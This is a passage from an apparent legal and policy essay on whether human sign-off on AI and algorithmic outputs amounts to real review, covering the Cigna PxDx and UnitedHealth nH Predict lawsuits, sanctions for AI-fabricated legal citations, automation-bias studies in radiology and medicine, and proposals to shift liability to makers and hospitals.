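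Whether the extra tests are wasteful depends on how good the radiologist is. In the example, she dismissed 99 flags, one of them wrongly. If a follow-up scan costs $500, scanning all 99 patients again costs $49,500 and finds one bleed. With $1 million at stake, that is worth doing under Hand's formula even if no patient ever sues. For a better radiologist who wrongly dismisses one flag in 10,000, the scans would cost $5 million for each bleed found. She might order them anyway, because she could be sued for a missed bleed but wouldn't pay for the scans. Baird similarly argues that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays for them through higher healthcare spending.

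The remaining option is to read the scan twice and record both readings. The 2026 experiment supports this, but more weakly than its headline result suggests. A second reading reduced the share siding with the patient to 52.9%, so a radiologist who missed the bleed twice would still face roughly even odds of losing. A follow-up scan might have found the bleed and prevented the lawsuit. The second reading also takes time that the practice has to pay for. Bernstein says each practice must weigh this trade-off for itself, and Bettelheim asks whether doctors can find the time at all. A practice that considers only its own costs and legal risk may therefore prefer the extra scan, even where a careful second look would have served the patient just as well.

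## Approvals given in seconds: insurers' doctors and a teleradiology firm

Mock jurors blamed a radiologist less when they heard that she had read the scan twice, but nobody told them how long she took. In several real disputes, the main complaint is that the professional spent too little time. Patients accuse two large American health insurers of letting software decide which care to pay for, while doctors signed the refusals in seconds or did not really decide. Neither case has reached a verdict, and the insurers deny the central accusation.

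### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a process the insurer Cigna uses to review claims. Four months later patients sued in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action that eventually had six named plaintiffs. They allege that PxDx flags treatments that don't match pre-set criteria, and that Cigna's doctors then reject the claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening a patient's file. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica cited documents showing that the doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

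At that rate, 300,000 refusals would take 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Spending three minutes on each would take 15,000 hours.

Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the plaintiffs misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on these patients' claims broke federal benefits law.

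In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California decided which claims could go ahead. At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the conduct they describe would be unlawful. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) covers three claims, two of them under ERISA, the federal law on employer-provided benefits.

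| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna wrongly refused benefits (ERISA) | Dismissed for all six plaintiffs | They identified no plan term that entitled them to the treatment |
| Cigna breached its duty to follow the plans' terms (ERISA) | Allowed for three | The plans allegedly promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity |
| Cigna broke a state law on who may refuse care (California's Unfair Competition Law) | Allowed for two | The law reserves that decision for a licensed clinician |

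Cigna argued that it had kept its promise, because the plaintiffs alleged that doctors used PxDx to refuse claims. Drozd disagreed. He wrote that, even if Cigna had discretion to interpret the plan, a plan that promises a medical director's decision does not let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On the state-law claim, he added that doctors who allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on a request "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

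Drozd plainly rejected sign-off as a mere ritual, but he had to assume the facts. He decided one factual question on evidence, and he decided it against the plaintiffs. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, declared that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter to the patient, and that three of the plaintiffs had no such letter. They offered nothing to contradict her. Drozd therefore found that PxDx had not reviewed their claims, and he dismissed all three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, from the two surviving parts of the case.

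Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, brought his state-law claim too late. He had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned what Cigna was doing only from the 2023 article. Patients in his position can hardly tell from a refusal whether a doctor read their file.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs say they are challenging mass refusals "without meaningful medical review", an allegation they have yet to prove. By August 2026 only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were testifying once for both this case and *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, a similar class action in Connecticut. The lawyers proposed filing the request to represent a class on 29 October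 2026 and the last brief on it in March 2027. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in November 2023, had Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. They needed nursing or rehabilitation after a serious illness or injury, and UnitedHealth refused to pay for it or stopped paying. Some allege that they or their relatives got worse as a result, or that a relative died.

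They blame nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients. They say UnitedHealth used the estimate instead of a doctor's judgement, whatever the treating doctor recommended, and threatened to fire employees who departed from it.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but cannot refuse it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The company says only these directors refuse care, after reviewing each patient individually and without relying on nH Predict.

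The coordinators use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next coverage review. So even on the company's account, the program can influence when someone reviews a patient's coverage, though not what the doctor then decides.

In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on UnitedHealth's request to dismiss the case. Medicare members must normally complete a four-stage appeal before suing, and none of these plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the final stage, so that no patient could finish. He had to assume these allegations were true.

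Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims because the Medicare Act overrides state law on any subject that federal Medicare rules cover, and those rules already cover how a plan decides what to pay for. One of the dismissed claims was for negligence per se, in which breaking a statute counts as carelessness. Another was for insurance bad faith, which would have required him to judge whether using nH Predict was reasonable, a question very close to the one a court decides in a negligence case.

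The two surviving claims were for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in the contract. UnitedHealth wrote in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. A court need only compare what UnitedHealth did with what it wrote to rule on these claims.

Tunheim also dismissed a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which Drozd allowed two plaintiffs to use against Cigna. ERISA leaves state insurance laws in force, but the Medicare Act preserves only state laws on licensing and insurers' solvency. California workers with employer health plans may therefore have a protection that retirees on Medicare lack.

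No court has found that nH Predict refused anyone's care, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no ruling on whether the plaintiffs may represent a class. The dispute is now about money, and the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid because their premiums paid for a review process they did not get. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar lawsuits that challenge a price filed with a regulator. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed it to add that defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

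### Paying for a decision

Federal law is one reason the patients did not simply sue for negligence. Another is that an insurer's doctor does not treat the patient, so it is debatable whether she owes the patient a duty of care. Each patient would also have to show that a proper review would have led to payment and prevented an injury, which is hard to prove for thousands of people at once.

A contract claim avoids much of this. An insurer that promised a doctor's decision but supplied only a doctor's signature has broken its promise, even if a doctor who read the whole file would also have refused to pay. The overpayment theory applies the same reasoning to damages, because the member lost part of what she paid for whether or not the refusal was medically right.

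This protection depends on what the plan promises, however. Cigna's plans allegedly promised a decision by a medical director. UnitedHealth's wording is looser, so the company could argue that a nurse who relied heavily on nH Predict was still "clinical services staff" making a decision. An insurer could also rewrite its documents to say that software decides, which would end the contract claim for future members unless another law forbade the arrangement. Drozd read California's law as forbidding it, writing that Californians can no longer accept a medical decision by someone or something other than a licensed professional in exchange for a lower premium.

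When the government pays for care, doctors can also sign off on decisions they haven't really made. In 2024 The Radiology Group, an Atlanta company that reads scans remotely, paid about $3.1 million to settle a federal lawsuit. AI Standard of Care's *AI Misdiagnosis Case Tracker* reports that unlicensed workers in India interpreted patients' scans and that radiologists approved the results in as little as 30 seconds. The tracker presents this as shown by the evidence, but the case settled without a trial to test that evidence. It also labels the case "AI Interpretation", although it describes scans being interpreted by people.

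It makes little difference for the radiologist whether an unlicensed worker or a program wrote the draft, because neither may practise medicine. If she does not look at the scan, no licensed doctor has read it. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover money from anyone who knowingly bills it for work that did not meet its conditions for payment, without showing that a patient was injured. A firm that bills the government for a radiologist's reading but provides only her approval therefore risks liability under the Act, even if every report is correct.

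### What California asks of the reviewer

Drozd applied a provision that predates California's AI legislation. It allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, added rules on software to the same section of the state's health code. It bars AI systems and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds. A competent licensed clinician must make the decision by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

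The law also bars insurers from using software that bases its output solely on data about groups of patients or replaces the decisions of healthcare providers. It lets state regulators inspect the software.

SB 1120 lists what the clinician must consider but does not define an adequate review. It sets no minimum time and does not require her to open the full record or write down her reasons. Nobody could plausibly consider a recommendation, a history and a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. A doctor who spends 40 seconds on a summary the software prepared is harder to judge. She has seen something about all three, but only what the software selected, and the statute does not specify whether that counts as reviewing the history.

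The rule restricts only decisions that go against the patient, so an insurer can still let software approve a claim instantly. That is sensible, because an approval doesn't deny anyone care. But SB 1120 probably does not help Medicare Advantage members, given Tunheim's reasoning, and federal law generally exempts self-funded employer plans from state insurance rules.

### What a time log can prove

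Review software usually records when someone opened a file and when she approved it. These times are much better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. A doctor who refused a claim one second after it appeared on her screen did not read the patient's history, but a doctor who kept the file open for ten minutes may not have read it either.

Cigna's 1.2 seconds is an average, and doctors who approve claims in batches may never spend 1.2 seconds looking at any single claim. A doctor who takes 20 minutes to sign a batch of 1,000 has the same average whether she spent that time studying 20 of the files or none. A record of which files she opened would be more informative. The Radiology Group's 30 seconds is a minimum, so it doesn't show how long a typical reading took. Thirty seconds would be alarming for a scan of several hundred images but might be enough for a simple wrist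 X-ray.

A short review can be a good one if the question is narrow. Cigna refused one plaintiff's claim because the billing code was "missing or invalid", which a person can confirm at a glance. Even a mismatch between a test and a diagnosis might take only seconds to confirm if doctors have already carefully listed which tests suit which diagnoses. This is probably the best argument for a process like PxDx, but it applies only to claims in which nothing about the individual patient could change the answer. Such a quick check also does not fulfil a promise that a medical director will decide each case.

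Another kind of evidence is the override rate, meaning how often reviewers reject the software's recommendation. Suppose a program wrongly recommends refusing 2% of claims, and a careful doctor catches half of those errors. She should overturn about 10 of every 1,000 recommendations. The chance that she would overturn none of them is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a record with no overrides strongly suggests that she is not catching errors at that rate. But if the program is wrong only once in 10,000 claims, even an excellent reviewer will probably overturn none of the 1,000. The override rate therefore means little without an independent measurement of the program's error rate.

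The plaintiffs in *Lokken* allege that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appeal are reversed. If patients appeal only 10 of every 1,000 refusals and win 9, the reversal rate is 90%, but nobody knows how many of the other 990 were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and they may send in new records that the first reviewer never had. The figure is even weaker evidence of error if, as the plaintiffs themselves argue, UnitedHealth pays late-stage claims to avoid a final ruling, because some reversals would then be tactical rather than admissions of error.

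In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026), Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce records going back to 2017, two years before it began using nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. She cited a US Senate investigation which found that the insurer's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. This is useful circumstantial evidence, but naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time, so new staff or policies could explain some of the increase.

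Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on nH Predict's goals, the savings it expected when it bought naviHealth, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. She did not order it to produce the program's source code, data or rules, which she considered irrelevant to the contract claims. Without showing how the program worked, the plaintiffs can still try to show that it made the decisions, much as the cardiologist in *Skounakis* could criticise a drug combination without understanding the software that chose it.

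She also ordered the company to produce material on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors. This may be the most revealing evidence, because time logs and override rates can't show whether reviewers were free to disagree with the program. If coordinators risked their jobs by departing from its estimate, as the plaintiffs allege, they lacked the authority to review a file meaningfully, however long they spent on it.

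## Whether a duty to check produces real checking

An insurer's reviewer who risks her job by disagreeing with a program has little reason to look hard for its mistakes. Lawyers have an incentive to check, because courts have fined, suspended and publicly named those who didn't. Checking is also quick, since looking up a citation takes about three minutes. If a legal duty can produce real checking in any profession, it should have done so among lawyers.

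### Fewer new cases in 2026

The main evidence is a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. New cases have begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

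Before that, the numbers had climbed steeply despite the sanctions. The database listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Among the US entries that involved a lawyer, Vaquill (2026) counted 4 from 2023 (the year of *Mata*), 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October.

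Part of the recent fall may come from delays in finding cases. The four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older decisions since then. Late additions could raise the 2026 figures too, especially for the latest quarters, where there has been the least time to find cases.

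Cases of false AI citations show no sign of falling in Britain yet. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected UK cases, which grew from 76 on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The 24 additions came more than a year after the High Court's warning in *Ayinde*.

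### Better software or more careful lawyers

Neither the rise nor the fall shows how carefully lawyers check. In Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database's own notes explain that it covers court decisions and not the wider universe of fake citations. The number of decisions in a year (D) depends on four things:

D = N × h × (1 − c) × d

N is the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI, and h is the share in which the AI fabricates something. Lawyers catch a share c of those fabrications before filing, and a share d of the rest end in a recorded decision. Only c measures checking. The invented figures below show how far c can move in the opposite direction from what the number of recorded decisions suggests.

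| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI (N) | 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| AI fabricates something (h) | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Lawyer catches it (c) | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| The rest end in a decision (d) | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Decisions (D) | 100 | 300 | 150 |

Decisions triple in the second year although lawyers have become much more careful. They halve in the third year, when lawyers have gone back to their old habits but use better software.

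AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey which found that 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too, since judges now know what to look for and opponents can recover their fees for finding fakes. Robert reports that Charlotin mostly attributes the recent decline to better AI models and tools. If he is right, h has fallen and c may not have changed.

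A fall in d could also hide errors. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Judges are more likely to miss these than invented cases.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help separate these explanations. Both groups use the same improving software, but only lawyers can lose a licence. If sanctions were driving the decline, lawyers' cases should be falling faster. Vaquill found 885 US entries for self-represented litigants and 587 for lawyers, but the published quarterly totals don't separate the two groups.

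It would be even better to draw court filings at random and look up every citation, but no such audit appears to exist. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describes one for science, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, and found that preprint moderation and journal publication had caught only a fraction of them. Scientists put their names to their papers and can look up a reference as easily as a lawyer can look up a case. The number of fakes that got through suggests that making a check easy is not enough when nobody has a strong reason to do it.

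### What penalties have been shown to do

No study appears to have compared courts, or periods, with different penalties. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) comes closest. It reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers and found that serious consequences were markedly less common for those who promptly admitted the error. This is evidence of how judges treat lawyers they have already caught, and it may encourage lawyers to admit errors, but it can't show whether anyone checked a brief more carefully before filing it.

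The timing of the 2026 decline is only weak evidence of deterrence. Penalties jumped in March, with the Sixth Circuit's fines and the large Oregon award, and the number of cases fell in the next two quarters. But courts often issue decisions months after the brief, so many second-quarter decisions must concern briefs filed before March. The size of the jump is also uncertain, because ComplexDiscovery puts US sanctions for February at just $250, while the fines in the Kansas patent case, dated 2 February, alone came to $12,000.

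Oregon would be a good place to look for an effect because its appeals court has published set charges for each kind of error. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (December 2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals made a lawyer pay $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law, $2,000 in all. At the costs used earlier, looking up one citation takes $20 of a lawyer's time and reading the case takes $200. The $500 charge makes the lookup worthwhile if there is more than a 4% chance that the case is fake and the court notices. The $1,000 charge makes reading worthwhile only if the chance of being caught in a false statement is above 20%. A lawyer who considered only these charges would therefore look up the cases but leave many of them unread.

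The court has since said in an undated notice that it is receiving an "increasing number" of filings with fabricated authorities. The increase does not show that the price list failed, since the number might have risen faster without it. Buckley (2026) reports in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* that the Oregon Supreme Court also made its first rulings on AI fabrications in June 2026.

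For some lawyers, the fine may matter less than what follows it. Michael Morgan paid $1,000 in the Wyoming hoverboard case for a motion he never read. Calvert reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in a case there because of it, saying Morgan had not shown he had learned from his mistakes. Losing work in another state could easily cost him more than $1,000. But most lawyers who get caught face less than this. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, or about one in four, and the median amount was $3,000.

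### Certificates and policies

Some courts have tried to require checking directly, mostly by making lawyers sign a statement more specific than the brief. The statement's value depends on whether a lawyer could comply with it and still miss an error.

In *Ringo*, the Oregon court let the lawyer file a replacement brief only if he certified that he had drafted it without generative AI, had read every case and other source of law in it, and had verified that every source existed. The Oregon Court of Appeals required the same certification in *Williams v. Honl* in April 2026, in addition to the fee award of just over $8,000.

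The third promise would have made little difference in *Williams*. The judges described six of the nine cases in the original brief as "existing cases", but the brief attached invented quotations to them or cited them for claims they did not plausibly support. The lawyer could have looked up all six and truthfully certified that they existed. The promise to read the cases is more demanding, because anyone who reads a case alongside the brief should notice that a quotation is missing from the case. But the certificate does not require that comparison. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* does require it, because it says anyone who uses AI must verify that quotations appear in the case and that paraphrases are "objectively reasonable".

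Courts elsewhere have asked for less, or for something different.

| Requirement | What the lawyer must do | Could she comply and miss the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure on the first page (Northern District of Texas) | State that she used generative AI | Yes, without opening a case |
| A 2026 state court rule | Verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | Yes, if a real case does not support the point |
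| Oregon certificate | Draft without AI, read every source and verify that it exists | Yes, if she does not compare the source with the brief |
| Philadelphia order | Share the firm's AI policy with other lawyers | Yes, because it requires no check |
| Delaware order | Describe under oath how the firm checked the citations | Yes, but she would have to admit to a check that she skipped |

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Texas rule, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the state rule. With a disclosure, the judge and the opponent at least know which briefs to examine, although the work of checking shifts to them.

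In the January 2026 Philadelphia case, Judge Mark Kearney wanted the local lawyer's AI policy to serve as a "lesson" to others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). A good policy might help the lawyers who receive it, but a firm can have one and still file fabricated material. Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York firm, wrote in an April 2026 apology to a bankruptcy court that its comprehensive AI policies "were not followed", as Barago recounts.

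A Delaware case is even harder to explain by a lack of policy or training. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, Richard Rollo signed a brief containing fabricated quotations. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The day after his opponents pointed out the errors, and after he had admitted in writing that nobody had verified the AI's output, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The corrected brief still cited one case for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries, although that case concerned the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

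In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will responded with unusually precise questions, which she ordered Rollo to answer under oath. She asked what instructions he had given the paralegal, which tools they had used, whether a lawyer had compared the citations with the text of the cases, and whether Rollo had personally read the opinions before filing the correction. Answering those questions without having done the work is much harder than signing a certificate. But she asked them only after the errors came to light. A firm that recorded the answers for every brief would be better placed to find errors before filing. Rollo eventually paid $2,500. Brinsa reports that the court spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

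### Reviewers who do look

Rollo's correction failed because nobody compared it properly with the cases. In other professions, a reviewer may examine the evidence and still accept a wrong answer from the software. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, since the 1990s, at first mostly with simulated flight tasks. Some of the clearest results have since come from radiology.

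In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. All of them could see the mammograms, so access to the evidence did not prevent these errors.

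Training in how AI goes wrong does not eliminate the problem either. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. Those who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have narrowed the gap.

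Explanations have also helped less than one might hope. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, gave 457 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Their diagnoses were right 73% of the time without AI. An AI model with a built-in bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, reduced their accuracy by 11.3 points. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that could easily be chance. This counts against proposals, like Berz's, that each output should come with an explanation, since the clinicians had one and mostly failed to use it to spot the flaw.

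### Accountability can push either way

The law's usual remedy is to hold the reviewer responsible, and some older research supports it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same effect.

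A radiologist's accountability is more complicated, because the record may contain the AI's opinion as well as her own. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a small 2023 experiment, *Can Incorrect Artificial Intelligence Results Impact Radiologists, and If So, What Can We Do About It?* Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in several sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. For eight patients, the supposed AI raised a false alarm. Without AI, the radiologists wrongly asked for a follow-up in 51.4% of their readings of these eight patients' X-rays. With the false alarm, the figure was 80.5% when the researchers said the AI's results would be deleted, and 86.0% when they said the results would stay on file.

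Most of the increase came from the AI's advice. Keeping the record added another 5.5 points, a modest effect in a tiny sample, but the direction fits the fear of lawsuits that Bernstein's colleague Grayson Baird described. If that fear is the cause, legal exposure makes a radiologist less likely to use her own judgement.

This may be why sanctions suit lawyers better than doctors. A lawyer who fears a judge's penalty for a fabricated citation can check the AI's answer against a source that settles the matter, but a doctor who fears liability has no such source, and the easiest protection may be to agree with the AI.

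### Judging before seeing the answer

If the AI's answer distorts the reviewer's judgement, she could record her own view before seeing it. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, but they could not tell whether the extra reading made her more accurate.

In a 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose ways to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal with an AI's help. Some versions of the tool forced people to think before they relied on its advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. These versions reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced it the most, which suggests that busy professionals might resist them.

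The results from medical imaging are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it.

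Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and makes 50 mistakes. A radiologist who always agrees with it makes the same 50. If judging first leads her to reject 40% of the wrong answers, she corrects 20 of them. But if it also leads her to reject 3% of the 950 right answers, she adds 28 or 29 new mistakes, and her patients are worse off. If the AI is instead wrong on 200 of the 1,000 scans, she corrects 80 mistakes and adds 24 at the same rates. A hospital that doesn't know its tool's error rate can't tell whether judging first helps or harms its patients.

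### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to supervise algorithms used by governments. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require, such as noticing and correcting a wrong risk score. He also argues that by treating human oversight as effective, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools, because officials can point to the human reviewer as the safeguard and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

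Green would therefore put the burden on the institution before anyone uses the tool. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject that justification.

Much of the evidence from medicine supports him. A hospital that adopts a risk score and tells doctors they remain responsible has created a duty to check it, but nobody may have tested whether doctors can tell when the score is wrong. If they can't, their approval is a formality, however conscientious they are.

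His argument fits citations much less well. In *Leiske*, opposing lawyers found the fabrications within five days of the filing, and in *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers found them in about two weeks. They had no special skill that Schwartz or Rollo lacked. They looked for the cases and could tell clearly from an independent source whether they existed. Human review of AI citations can work, and when it fails, it is usually because the person who signed the filing did not do it.

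Green could reply that a check people can do but often skip is still a poor safeguard, and the thousands of invented references in scientific papers support this. But the remedy is different: a stronger duty achieves little where people can't detect the error, whereas a court could make citation checks harder to skip. Hicks describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project for checking AI's work against court records, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. A court could run such a tool on every incoming brief. That would catch nearly all the invented cases, though someone would still have to read the real ones.

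### What a working review needs

Looking up a cited case works mainly because the reviewer compares the AI's output with a source the AI did not produce, so a mistake shows up as a mismatch. Schwartz lost this advantage when he asked ChatGPT to confirm the cases it had given him. The check is weaker for a radiologist, because she compares the output with an image that she may misread herself.

She also needs enough time to check everything that matters against the source. If one of a brief's 20 citations is fake, a lawyer who checks five at random has a 75% chance of missing it, which is reason enough to check them all. Restrepo and colleagues argue that the odds may be worse for someone who checks only the opening paragraphs, because a chatbot can produce sound analysis for a while before it starts making things up. They base this on a deliberately simplified mathematical model with values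 they chose, so it doesn't show where fakes usually appear in real briefs.

More time does not eliminate automation bias, though. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

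A reviewer who knows the error rates can better decide where to spend her time and how readily to disagree. Finding a mistake changes the outcome only if she has the authority to act on it, which Michael Doell lacked as the junior lawyer in the Kansas case.

An institution can find out whether its reviewers meet these conditions by planting errors. Airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners watch. A law firm could slip 20 invented or misdescribed cases into drafts, and a hospital could add 20 scans with readings known to be wrong to a training queue kept separate from patient care. The share that reviewers catch is a direct estimate of e, the quantity in the fuller version of Hand's formula that courts otherwise have to guess. If they catch 18, the review is probably worth its cost. If they catch one, the institution learns, before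 a client or patient is harmed, that its approvals offer almost no protection.

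## Proposals to share liability with makers and hospitals

Several scholars and professional bodies want the law to move some liability from doctors to the companies that make AI tools and the institutions that choose them. When a patient is hurt, the doctor who approved the AI's result is the obvious person to sue. That is true even if the hospital has planted 20 errors in the AI's results as a test and found that its doctors caught only one, which would show that their review catches few of the AI's errors.

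### Errors the user can't foresee

Negligence law expects people to guard against risks they can foresee. In a 2020 article, *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, the law professor Andrew Selbst argued that AI tools make this rule hard to apply because their users often cannot predict how they will fail. A doctor may know that a program is wrong for 5 patients in 100 but be unable to tell which 5. The program is useful partly because it finds patterns she can't see, so her own sense of what looks right is a poor test of its output.

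This argument leaves open whether courts will hold too many doctors liable. If a judge accepts that a doctor could not have foreseen the error, the doctor was not negligent, and the patient may get nothing. Otherwise, the doctor must pay for a mistake she had no means of finding. Selbst was at least as worried about patients going uncompensated as about doctors being held liable for such mistakes.

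English courts would probably not accept the argument in its broadest form. As Berz explains, a defendant only has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, and every doctor knows that a diagnostic program can miss a disease. But the patient must identify a precaution that a reasonable doctor would have taken against that risk. With a risk score, the only precaution may be to order all the tests that the score was meant to make unnecessary.

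In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger. She argued that the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a valve had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts still blamed operator error.

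Her crumple zone idea fits Michael Doell, the junior lawyer in Kansas who had little power to challenge the brief he was punished for signing, but not Steven Schwartz, who could have looked up the cases he cited at any time. In medicine the idea is still mostly a prediction, since no reported ruling has yet found a clinician negligent for relying on AI.

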